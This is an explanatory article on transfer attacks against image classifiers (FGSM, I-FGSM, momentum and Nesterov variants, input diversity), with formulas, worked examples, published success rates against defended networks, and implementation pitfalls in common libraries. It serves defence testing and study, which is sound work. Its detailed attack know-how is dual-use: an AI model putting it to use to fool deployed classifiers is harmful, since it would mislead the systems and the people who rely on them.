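# Testing image-classifier defences with transfer attacks: momentum, input diversity, translation invariance and scale invariance

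## What a transfer attack is and the basic attack it starts from

An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. An adversarial example computed against one network often also fools another network with a different architecture and different training pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called this the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

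In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a surrogate model, whose parameters and gradients are available, to compute a small change to an image, then submits the changed image to the target model without having queried it before. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Four additions to the basic attack, published between 2017 and 2019, raised that share considerably: momentum, random resizing and padding, gradient smoothing, and averaging over scaled copies of the image.

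### The budget, the two models and the attacker's goal

With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a washer with a picture of a dog. Every test therefore sets a budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The constraint is ‖x_adv − x‖_∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, x_adv is the altered image, and the norm is the largest change to any value. A colour image stores three values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, and a budget of 16 lets each value rise or fall by up to 16. Papers that rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 16/255. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so all 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image can change by 16.

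Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a limit of this kind from the way computers store pictures. Storing each value in eight bits discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should not treat two images differently if they differ by less than that at every value. The budgets used in practice are much larger than this argument supports. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried budgets from 2 to 128 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then kept to 16 or less, because people perceive such changes as slight noise if they perceive them at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, still use 16 in their benchmark of transfer attacks.

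"White-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) reserves "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and "black-box" for one with minimal knowledge or none, who may still be able to send queries. A transfer attack is white-box on the surrogate and black-box on the target, so papers usually report both white-box and black-box results for the same batch of images. However, the attacker is not completely ignorant of the target in most published tests, because both models were trained on ImageNet. NIST lists access to data like the target's training data among the common assumptions of "gray-box" attacks.

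An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. Targeted attacks are far harder to transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports that untargeted examples that transfer are easy to find, but that targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never kept their chosen label on a second model. When the examples were made by attacking several surrogates together, a large proportion of the targeted ones did keep it.

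The target may be an ordinary network or one with a defence, and most defences belong to a few families. Adversarial training trains the model on adversarial examples computed against its current state; ensemble adversarial training adds examples computed on other, fixed models. Input transformation alters each picture before classification, for instance by JPEG compression or random resizing, to try to disrupt the perturbation. Denoising, or purification, uses another model to try to remove the perturbation and restore something like the clean image. Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and returns the most frequent label, which gives a provable guarantee against sufficiently small changes.

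Transfer attacks are useful against such targets partly because they can expose gradient masking, in which a defence makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were. A white-box attack on the defended model then fails because it has no usable gradient, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. A transfer attack gets its gradient from another model, and Kurakin and colleagues describe defences of this type as highly vulnerable to it.

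### One step and several: FGSM and I-FGSM

All four additions modify the same simple procedure, which starts from the loss J(x, y) that training minimises. For a classifier, this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y for the image x. The attacker tries to increase this loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, computes ∇ₓJ in a single pass.

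The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the sign of each of those numbers:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because that would raise the loss the most if the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values. The change in loss would then be the sum, over all values, of gradient times shift. If each value can shift by at most ε, this sum is largest when every value shifts by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the gradients' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of pixel values while ε stays fixed, which is how Goodfellow and colleagues explain why many invisible changes can add up to one large change in the output.

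I-FGSM, the iterative version, takes several smaller steps and computes a fresh gradient before each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here α is the step size, and Clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value and within the range 0 to 255. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the method, used twenty steps of size 1 at a budget of 16. Later papers mostly divide the budget by the number of steps, so ten steps at the same budget have a size of 1.6. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step, to lower the loss for that label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a variant that starts from a random point within the budget.

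Three made-up pixel values show the difference between FGSM and I-FGSM. Suppose they are 120, 200 and 250, with gradients of +0.003, −0.0001 and +0.02, and the budget is 16. FGSM moves them to 136, 184 and 266, and the last is then clipped to 255. The second value moves the full 16 even though its gradient is 200 times smaller in magnitude than the third's. I-FGSM with a step of 1.6 first moves the values to 121.6, 198.4 and 251.6, then recomputes the gradients. If only the second gradient has changed sign, the next step gives 123.2, 200.0 and 253.2, which returns the second value to its starting point.

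### Stronger on the surrogate, weaker elsewhere

I-FGSM follows the surrogate's loss much more closely than FGSM does and fools the surrogate far more often, but it tends to fool other models less often. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which introduced the momentum method MI-FGSM, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed untargeted examples on the network Inception-v3 from 1,000 images that all their models had classified correctly. The budget was 16, and I-FGSM took ten steps. The success rate is the share of adversarial examples that a model misclassifies.

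| Attack, computed on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% |

The nine extra gradients raised the attack's success rate to 100% on the surrogate but lowered it by 5.4 percentage points on the closely related model. As Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on other models gradually fell.

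Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had already found this pattern in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. At the same budget, 47% of FGSM examples transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, against 33% for the iterative attack. Those figures count only examples that fooled the surrogate, which probably overstates FGSM's advantage, because FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images and those images may be easier to fool. Over all images, the error rates were 45% for FGSM and 42% for the iterative attack, a much smaller gap.

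Later experiments with other networks also found that I-FGSM can transfer worse than plain FGSM. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, ran I-FGSM for one to five steps on the small network ResNet-18. Two steps were enough for 100% success on ResNet-18, but images made with four or more steps transferred worse than those made with FGSM. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 99.6% of I-FGSM images fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, and 36.5% fooled the older network VGG-16. With FGSM, 49.2% fooled ResNet-50 and 54.6% fooled VGG-16.

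The usual explanation is that FGSM underfits and I-FGSM overfits. FGSM relies on a straight-line approximation of the loss, which breaks down over the distance the whole budget allows. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin and colleagues had already seen signs of this when they fed altered image files to Inception-v3 without printing and photographing them first. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets, then did hardly better until the budget passed 32. As for I-FGSM, according to Dong and colleagues, different networks learn similar but not identical class boundaries around an image, and greedy small steps easily end in regions of high loss that only the surrogate has. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) also attribute the problem to overfitting in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, as do Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) in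 *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, who write of attacks that overfit artifacts of the surrogate.

This account is plausible, but others are possible. Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient directions computed near the clean image transfer better than those computed further away, where the image no longer resembles the networks' training data. They tested this by making the early steps larger and the late ones smaller. Transfer improved by a little under 3% on average but still fell short of FGSM, so the result is modest support at best.

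The total size of the perturbation may also contribute. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full budget, whereas under I-FGSM a value whose gradient keeps changing sign, like the second one in the example above, ends close to where it started. Two perturbations with the same budget can therefore differ considerably in total size. Dong and colleagues mention greater total size as one possible reason why their momentum method transfers better.

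The term "overfitting" suggested where to look for remedies, whatever the exact mechanism. Dong and colleagues proposed treating the search for an adversarial example as a kind of training, and Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) spelled out the analogy in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. The perturbed image corresponds to the network's weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the unseen target to the test data. Good transfer then corresponds to good generalisation, and I-FGSM on one surrogate resembles a model that has memorised a training set of one item.

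Lin and colleagues apply the two standard remedies for overfitting in network training, a better optimiser and more varied data, to transfer attacks. Momentum improves the optimiser. Attacking several surrogates at once corresponds to more varied data, and so does altering the input image, which makes one surrogate behave somewhat like several. The analogy is loose, because generalisation in ordinary learning relies on training and test data coming from the same source, and nothing guarantees that a defended target resembles an undefended surrogate in that way.

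More steps can improve transfer if something limits the overfitting. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) tested attacks that already combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing, and found that fifty steps beat ten by 6.9% on average against undefended models.

### The attack loop and its three adjustable places

I-FGSM repeats a short cycle: take the gradient, step along its sign, clip. The four methods leave the step and the clipping alone and intervene before them, at three places. With m as the number of image copies in use and φᵢ as the alteration applied to the i-th copy, one pass through the general loop looks like this:

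$$g_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(\phi_i(x_t), y)$$

$$\tilde{g}_t = W * g_t$$

$$a_{t+1} = \mu \cdot a_t + \frac{\tilde{g}_t}{\|\tilde{g}_t\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(a_{t+1})\}$$

The first line determines which image is used to compute the gradient. The diverse inputs method (DIM) of Xie and colleagues uses a single copy of the image. At each step, with some probability, it resizes the copy at random and pads it with zeros. The scale-invariant method (SIM) of Lin and colleagues makes several copies, divides their pixel values by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and averages the resulting gradients.

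In the second line the attacker processes the gradient before using it. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) introduced the translation-invariant method (TI), which does this by convolving the gradient (the asterisk) with W, a small grid of weights. The convolution replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbours. This smoothing approximates averaging over many slightly shifted copies of the image, so the idea behind TI belongs with the first line even though the computation happens in the second.

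In the third line, MI-FGSM keeps a running total a of past gradients, with a decay factor μ that sets how much of the old total it keeps at each step. It divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it, because gradients from different steps can differ greatly in scale. NI-FGSM, the Nesterov variant that Lin and colleagues proposed, keeps the same total but also changes the first line, taking the gradient at a point further along the accumulated direction, xₜ + α · μ · aₜ.

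Each addition can be switched off. With one unaltered copy, a W that leaves the gradient unchanged, and μ = 0, the loop reduces to I-FGSM. The division in the third line then doesn't affect the result, because dividing by a positive number changes no signs. Taking a single step of size ε reduces the loop further, to FGSM. This provides a way to check code for these attacks, which should produce the same images as plain I-FGSM when all the additions are off.

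## Accumulating gradients: momentum and the Nesterov look-ahead

I-FGSM uses each gradient for one step and then discards it. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and steps along the sign of that total. Boris Polyak proposed momentum in 1964 to speed up gradient descent, the standard procedure for minimising a function by repeatedly moving against its slope. Momentum helps the search get through narrow valleys and past small humps. Dong and colleagues applied it to the perturbed image and used the resulting method to win both attack contests in a 2017 competition.

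### MI-FGSM line by line

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a number of steps T and a decay factor μ. The attack starts from the original image, x₀ = x, with an empty total, a₀ = 0, and repeats two lines T times:

$$a_{t+1} = \mu \cdot a_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(a_{t+1}), \qquad \alpha = \epsilon / T$$

The denominator in the first line is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every gradient the same overall weight when it is added to the total. Raw gradients can differ greatly in scale because, other things being equal, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the total probability the surrogate assigns to the wrong labels. A surrogate that assigns 99.9% probability to the right label can therefore produce a gradient up to a thousand times smaller than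 it does once the attack has fooled it. Without the division, the early gradients would add little to the total. Dong and colleagues say that any other norm would also work.

The decay factor μ sets how much old gradients count, since a gradient from k steps ago has weight μᵏ in the current total. At μ = 0 only the latest gradient counts, so the attack is I-FGSM. At μ = 1 the total is the plain sum of all gradients. After ten steps, the first gradient has 1/512 of the tenth's weight at μ = 0.5 and 512 times its weight at μ = 2.

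The second line uses only the sign of the total, so every value moves by exactly α whatever the size of its entry, but a larger entry takes more opposing gradients to change sign. Because α is the budget divided by the number of steps, no value can change by more than the budget, and a value changes by the full budget only if all T steps push it in the same direction. The attacker still has to keep pixel values between 0 and 255.

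A made-up image with two pixel values shows the effect. Suppose the step is 1.6, the decay is 1, and the first three normalised gradients are (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, −0.1) and (0.8, −0.2).

| Step | Normalised gradient | Running total | Change in second pixel, I-FGSM | Change in second pixel, MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | (0.9, −0.1) | (1.4, 0.4) | 0 | +3.2 |
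| 3 | (0.8, −0.2) | (2.2, 0.2) | −1.6 | +4.8 |

Both attacks move the first pixel by +4.8. They disagree about the second because I-FGSM gives each gradient's sign an equal vote, so two weak negative gradients outvote one strong positive one. MI-FGSM adds up the sizes as well, and 0.5 is more than 0.1 and 0.2 together. With a decay of 0.5 the total for the second pixel would turn negative at the third step, and the pixel would end at +1.6. (The example keeps the gradients the same for both attacks. In a real run the two images differ after the second step, so the third gradients would differ too.)

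The example also shows why the gradients are normalised. If the first gradient had been added to the total without normalisation, as (0.001, 0.001), the second would have outweighed it, and the second pixel would have reversed direction at step two, as it does under I-FGSM.

### What momentum changed in the tests

Dong and colleagues computed adversarial examples on each of four undefended networks and tried them on the other three, and also on three networks with ensemble adversarial training. Papers in this field call these three Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens; the first two are versions of Inception-v3 and the third is a version of Inception-ResNet-v2. The budget was 16, with ten steps and a decay of 1. These are the success rates for the examples computed on Inception-v3:

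| Target | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inc-v3ens3 (defended) | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inc-v3ens4 (defended) | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| IncRes-v2ens (defended) | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

MI-FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM and still fooled the surrogate on almost every image. Its success rate was more than double that of I-FGSM in ten of the twelve pairings of a surrogate with an undefended target. Against the defended networks it also roughly doubled the rate or better, but I-FGSM's rates there were very low, and MI-FGSM reached at most 26.1%, for examples computed on Inception-ResNet-v2 and tried on Inc-v3ens3. Momentum on a single surrogate was therefore a weak test of these defences. Attacking several surrogates together was considerably more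 successful in the same paper.

Dong and colleagues chose the decay factor μ by varying it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Success on each of the three undefended targets rose until μ was about 1.0 and then fell. Most later papers adopted 1.0 without repeating the search. However, this result comes from ten-step attacks on one surrogate. The weight of the oldest gradient depends on the number of steps as well as on μ, so a much longer attack might do better with a different value.

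The next test varied the number of steps from one to ten at a fixed budget. I-FGSM's examples transferred less well as the steps increased, but MI-FGSM's success rate stayed high. Momentum therefore largely removed the apparent trade-off between fooling the surrogate and fooling other models, at least up to ten steps.

Dong and colleagues also raised the budget from 1 to 40, with steps of size 1, and tested the images on ResNet-152. The success rate grew roughly linearly with the budget for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. An attacker using MI-FGSM can therefore reach a given success rate with a fainter perturbation.

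### Two explanations

Dong and colleagues' main explanation is that momentum helps the search escape poor local maxima, which are regions of high loss specific to the surrogate where I-FGSM tends to end. To support this, they measured the cosine similarity of successive steps, which is 1 when two steps point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over 1,000 images, the similarity was higher for MI-FGSM than for I-FGSM.

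This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a running total changes slowly whatever is added to it. Suppose ten normalised gradients had equal length and pointed in unrelated directions. The totals after nine and ten gradients would share nine terms, so their cosine similarity would be √(9/10), or about 0.95. Taking signs would lower it to about 0.8. With the same gradients, successive I-FGSM steps would have a similarity of about 0. The measurement confirms that momentum steadies the path, but momentum would do this even if steadiness had nothing to do with transfer.

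The other explanation is that steadier steps make the total perturbation larger, as measured by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). Ten steps of 1.6 grey levels (on the 0 to 255 scale) typically move a pixel value about 5 levels from its start if their signs are random, and 16 levels if their signs all agree. MI-FGSM lies between these extremes, probably closer to the second than I-FGSM does.

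The direction of the perturbation must matter as well as its size, because FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16 and still fooled Inception-v4 only 28.2% of the time, against 48.8% for MI-FGSM. It is less clear how much of MI-FGSM's gain over I-FGSM comes from size. Finding out would require comparing the two attacks at equal total size.

Dong and colleagues' experiments with an L2-norm budget don't settle the question either. In that version, each step has a fixed length and follows the accumulated gradient itself, not its sign. With six networks as surrogates and Inception-v3 as the target, momentum raised the success rate from 65.3% to 89.7%, so the benefit doesn't depend on taking signs. But a path that doubles back ends nearer its starting point in this version too.

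Momentum also doesn't remove all of the oscillation. Zhu (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, examined how the perturbation of individual pixels fluctuates between positive and negative during an attack, and added a "decay indicator" that adjusts the step to counter this.

### NI-FGSM: taking the gradient further ahead

A search with momentum can overshoot, because the accumulated total keeps pushing in the old direction after the slope has changed. Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, from 1983, reduces this by computing the gradient at the point the momentum is heading towards. If the slope has changed there, the correction arrives one step earlier. Lin and colleagues added this to MI-FGSM by taking the gradient at the look-ahead point xₜ + α · μ · aₜ. The step still starts from xₜ, and the rest of the method, including the L1 normalisation,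 stays the same. The first step is identical to that of MI-FGSM, since the accumulated total is still zero. Both methods compute one gradient per step.

Lin and colleagues compared MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM using 4 to 16 iterations. They generated adversarial images on Inception-v3 and tested them on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. NI-FGSM transferred better with the same number of iterations, and equally well with fewer.

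*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the original paper, gives a fuller comparison at ten steps. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 51.9% of images and MI-FGSM on 44.5%. Across three surrogates from the Inception family, NI-FGSM led MI-FGSM by 0.6 to 8.4 percentage points on undefended targets. On the three defended networks, which are more relevant to testing a defence, that lead disappeared. NI-FGSM did slightly worse in seven of nine pairings, tied in one and did slightly better in one.

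The look-ahead does better in another comparison. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (Wang, Yan and Wei, 2022) used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and reported that NI-FGSM fooled Inc-v3ens4 on 34.0% of images, against 30.7% for MI-FGSM. But that MI-FGSM figure is unusually high. Dong and colleagues got 15.2% with the same surrogate, target, budget, decay and number of steps, and Wang, Lin and colleagues got 13.7%. Differences of a few points between attacks mean little when the same attack's success rate can vary by a factor of two between papers, so it is best to compare attacks only within one paper's experiments.

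### How NI-FGSM can turn into MI-FGSM

The look-ahead adds the running total itself to the image, not its sign, so the scale of the total suddenly matters. With the normalisation as printed, that scale is tiny. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, and after division by the L1 norm their absolute values average 1/268,203. By the tenth step the total contains nine such gradients. Even if all nine agree in sign at every value, the average jump with a step of 1.6 and a decay of 1 is

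$$1.6 \times \frac{9}{268{,}203} \approx 0.00005 \text{ grey levels.}$$

The gradient at a point this close to xₜ is practically the same as the gradient at xₜ, so NI-FGSM as printed is practically MI-FGSM. The first jump is even smaller, at about 0.000006 grey levels on average. If the program stores pixel values between 0 and 1 as 32-bit floating-point numbers, rounding will remove a jump of that size for any value in the brighter half of the range.

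Dividing the gradient by the mean of its absolute values instead of their sum makes every entry 268,203 times larger. The jump then averages 1.6 grey levels before the second step and can average as much as 14.4 before the tenth. This choice determines whether the jump has any effect in NI-FGSM, but it makes no difference in MI-FGSM, because multiplying every total by the same positive number doesn't change any signs.

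The common libraries differ on this point. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, divides by the mean in its NI-FGSM. The ARES library, from a group at Tsinghua University, divides by the sum in its SI-NI-FGSM class, as THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.si_ni_fgsm* shows. SI-NI-FGSM combines the look-ahead with gradients averaged over scaled copies of the image, but the class uses only one copy by default. Because it also divides by the sum, its default settings give something very close to plain MI-FGSM.

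There is indirect but fairly strong evidence that the code Lin and colleagues released divides by the mean. The Torchattacks version of SI-NI-FGSM, which is documented as a modification of their repository, divides by the mean. Their GitHub README cites the earlier momentum attack code as a source, and the code Xie and colleagues published for DIM, their random-resizing attack, also uses the mean for its momentum. The published results support this too, since a jump of 0.00005 grey levels could hardly produce a lead of up to 8.4 points.

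The default settings also differ, as this comparison in grey levels shows. The THU-ML row covers both SI-NI-FGSM and the momentum attack in THU-ML's *Source code for ares.attack.mim*.

| Implementation | Budget | Step size | Steps | Divides the gradient by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, as printed | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | sum |
| Torchattacks, NI-FGSM | 8 | 2 | 10 | mean |
| THU-ML, both attacks | 4 | 1 | 20 | sum |
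| Xie and colleagues, DIM program | 16 | 1 | 20 | mean |

Only the first row has a step size equal to the budget divided by the number of steps. In the other rows, the steps add up to more than the budget, so a value can reach the limit early and the program has to clip it. The DIM program has momentum switched off by default. A tester who wants to reproduce published figures needs to set all these values by hand.

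A more serious fault can switch momentum off. In the GitHub bug report *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method* (2024), a user of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another common library, pointed out that its momentum attack relied on changing a stored variable in place. This apparently didn't work under TensorFlow, and the user believed that the attack was running as I-FGSM. If so, testing a defence with it would make the defence look much stronger than it is. In the figures from Dong and colleagues, losing momentum cuts the attack's success rate on Inception-v4 from 48.8% to 22.8%.

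Two quick checks catch both faults. If runs with μ = 0 and μ = 1 give identical images, momentum is off. For NI-FGSM, the tester can print the average distance between xₜ and the look-ahead point before the second step. This distance should be about one step size, and a value near zero means the program divides by the sum.

### Enhanced and spatial momentum

Later work kept the running total but changed the gradients that go into it. Wang, Lin and colleagues questioned whether the accumulated total is a good look-ahead direction, since it contains so much old information. They first tried a variant, PI-FGSM, that looks ahead along only the previous step's gradient. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, PI-FGSM had a 60.2% success rate on Inception-v4, compared with 51.9% for NI-FGSM.

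The enhanced momentum method, EMI-FGSM, computes gradients at eleven points on a line that runs through the current image, both forwards and backwards along the previous step's average gradient. It then adds the average of the eleven new gradients to the running total. The attack's success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 72.7%. On the defended networks it was only 10.9% to 20.3%, though this was an improvement on MI-FGSM's 6.5% to 13.7%.

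Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better direction. As further support, they sampled the points along the accumulated total, and transfer was considerably worse. However, the accumulated total is normally longer than a single gradient, so the sampled points probably differed in distance as well as direction, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Sampling at random around the image did worse than EMI-FGSM on undefended targets but slightly better on adversarially trained ones. The authors suggest that images with random noise resemble the examples those networks were trained on.

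Wang, Yan and Wei's spatial momentum averages the gradients of twelve copies of the image, each randomly padded and then resized to the original dimensions. The name is a little misleading, because this average carries nothing over from one step to the next. In attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2, spatial momentum alone succeeded 53.8% of the time, compared with 21.9% for I-FGSM and 47.9% for MI-FGSM. Adding a running total of gradients across steps raised the rate to 76.1%.

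These experiments are better evidence than the original cosine measurement for a link between steady steps and transfer. Averaging over copies also made successive gradients more alike, and a running total cannot explain that similarity because these experiments did not use one. The link is still only a correlation, since averaging over altered copies may help transfer for other reasons.

Both methods also need much more computation. Ten steps require 10 gradients with MI-FGSM, 110 with EMI-FGSM and 120 with spatial momentum. For spatial momentum, transfer rose quickly with the number of copies and levelled off after about twelve.

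## Taking the gradient on randomly resized and padded images

The diverse inputs method (DIM) randomly resizes and pads the image before the surrogate computes the gradient. Momentum changes how the attack uses the gradient afterwards, so an attacker can easily use both.

### A defence turned into an attack

The transformation comes from a defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which puts two random layers in front of ordinary classifiers. The first resizes a 299-pixel image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, and the second places the result at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. This gives each image 12,528 possible versions. On clean images, the layers lower Inception-v3's accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points.

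The defence did best against iterative attacks designed without knowledge of it. DeepFool and C&W, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools a network, cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%. With the random layers in front, its accuracy on the same images was 98.3% and 96.9% respectively. Against FGSM at a budget of 10, the layers raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. Xie and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks overfit the network they attack, so even a small change in size or position spoils the perturbation. Part of the difference may have a simpler cause, since the smallest successful perturbation leaves an image barely across the class boundary, where almost any change can push it back.

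The same group, Xie and colleagues, then used random resizing and padding in an attack. Since resized copies are hard to attack, computing the gradient on them should help the attack transfer, much as randomly altered training pictures keep a network from memorising its training set. They also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

### One image through one step

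DIM replaces the gradient in I-FGSM or MI-FGSM with

$$g_t = \nabla_{x_t} J(T(x_t; p), y)$$

where T returns the image unchanged with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it draws a size r from 299 to 329, resizes the image to r × r and places it at random in a 330 × 330 frame of zeros.

If r is 310, the attacker has 20 rows and 20 columns of padding to place. Drawing 5 rows for the top and 12 columns for the left leaves 15 rows for the bottom and 8 columns for the right, which is one of 21 × 21 = 441 possible positions. Counting from zero, the pixel in row 100 and column 100 of the original moves to row 104 and column 104 of the enlarged image, and then to row 109 and column 116 of the frame. The surrogate computes its loss on the whole frame. Inception-v3 can do this because its convolutional layers can process an image of any reasonable size.

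Backpropagation then continues through the padding and the resizing. The gradient entries for the 12,800 padding pixels are discarded, because no pixel of the original affects them. The other entries return to the pixels they came from, so the entry at row 109, column 116 becomes the entry for row 100, column 100 of the resized image. The program that Xie and colleagues released uses nearest-neighbour resizing, which turns 299 rows into 310 by duplicating 11 of them, and does the same with the columns. A pixel with two or four copies receives the sum of their gradients. The attack then uses the resulting 299 × 299 gradient as usual. The finished adversarial example is a 299 × 299 image with no padding.

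This only works if the transformation is differentiable. For any one random draw, resizing and padding are linear, so T(x) = Ax for some matrix A, and the chain rule gives the gradient as Aᵀ∇J(Ax). Multiplying by Aᵀ maps the gradient on the 330 × 330 transformed image back to the pixels of the 299 × 299 original. Rounding pixel values, by contrast, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so it would pass back no gradient.

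### One draw per step, not an average

DIM resembles expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique for making adversarial examples that survive changes such as rotation. At each step EOT averages the gradient over many random transformations:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \nabla_{x_t} J(T_i(x_t), y)$$

DIM uses a single draw (K = 1), which Xie and colleagues name as one difference from EOT. The other differences they name are that EOT was designed for white-box attacks and for robustness to the transformations themselves, whereas DIM uses the transformations to reduce overfitting to the surrogate.

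One draw gives a noisier gradient but takes no more computation than I-FGSM, apart from the slightly larger image. Ten steps of EOT with 30 draws each would need 300 gradients, while DIM needs ten. Momentum partly makes up for the noise because its running total combines the gradients from all the draws so far, although each comes from a slightly different image.

Some published "DIM" results use more than one draw. Yuan et al. gave every method in their comparison five repetitions per iteration to make the comparison fair. This is reasonable, but it brings DIM closer to EOT and requires five times as much compute, so their DIM figures aren't comparable with those from the original version.

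### Results at a budget of 15

Xie and colleagues tested DIM on 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They set p to 0.5 and used steps of size 1, with 18 steps by their program's formula. These are the success rates for examples computed on Inception-v3:

| Target | I-FGSM | DIM | MI-FGSM | DIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 14.8% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 63.9% |
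| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 11.6% | 27.8% | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.9% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Inc-v3ens3 (defended) | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 14.3% |
| Inc-v3ens4 (defended) | 2.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| IncRes-v2ens (defended) | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.0% |

All four attacks fooled the surrogate on 99.9% of images. On Inception-v4, DIM and momentum each multiplied the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a little over three when used alone, and together they multiplied the odds by about ten. This is roughly what one would expect if the two worked independently, and it fits Xie and colleagues' view that they reduce overfitting in different ways.

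The defended networks were still hard to fool. DIM without momentum did worse on them than single-step FGSM, which fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 8.0% of images. ResNet-152 was the best surrogate, but examples made on it with both momentum and input diversity fooled IncRes-v2ens only 19.0% of the time. Xie and colleagues called this relatively weak and then attacked six surrogates at once.

They also added random resizing to C&W, an attack that doesn't take sign steps. Its transfer success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 5.7% to 16.8%, so the benefit isn't limited to the FGSM family.

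Xie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that networks trained on the same pictures have similarly shaped class boundaries, and that an example which still works after small transformations lies well inside a wrong region, so it is more likely to fool another network too.

### Choosing p, the number of steps and the step size

At p = 0, DIM is the same as I-FGSM, or MI-FGSM if momentum is on. At p = 1, the surrogate never receives the original image. Xie and colleagues varied p between these extremes, using six surrogates together, and found that a higher p raised success on the held-out network and lowered it on the surrogates. Much of the gain in transfer came at small p, where success on the surrogates fell only slightly.

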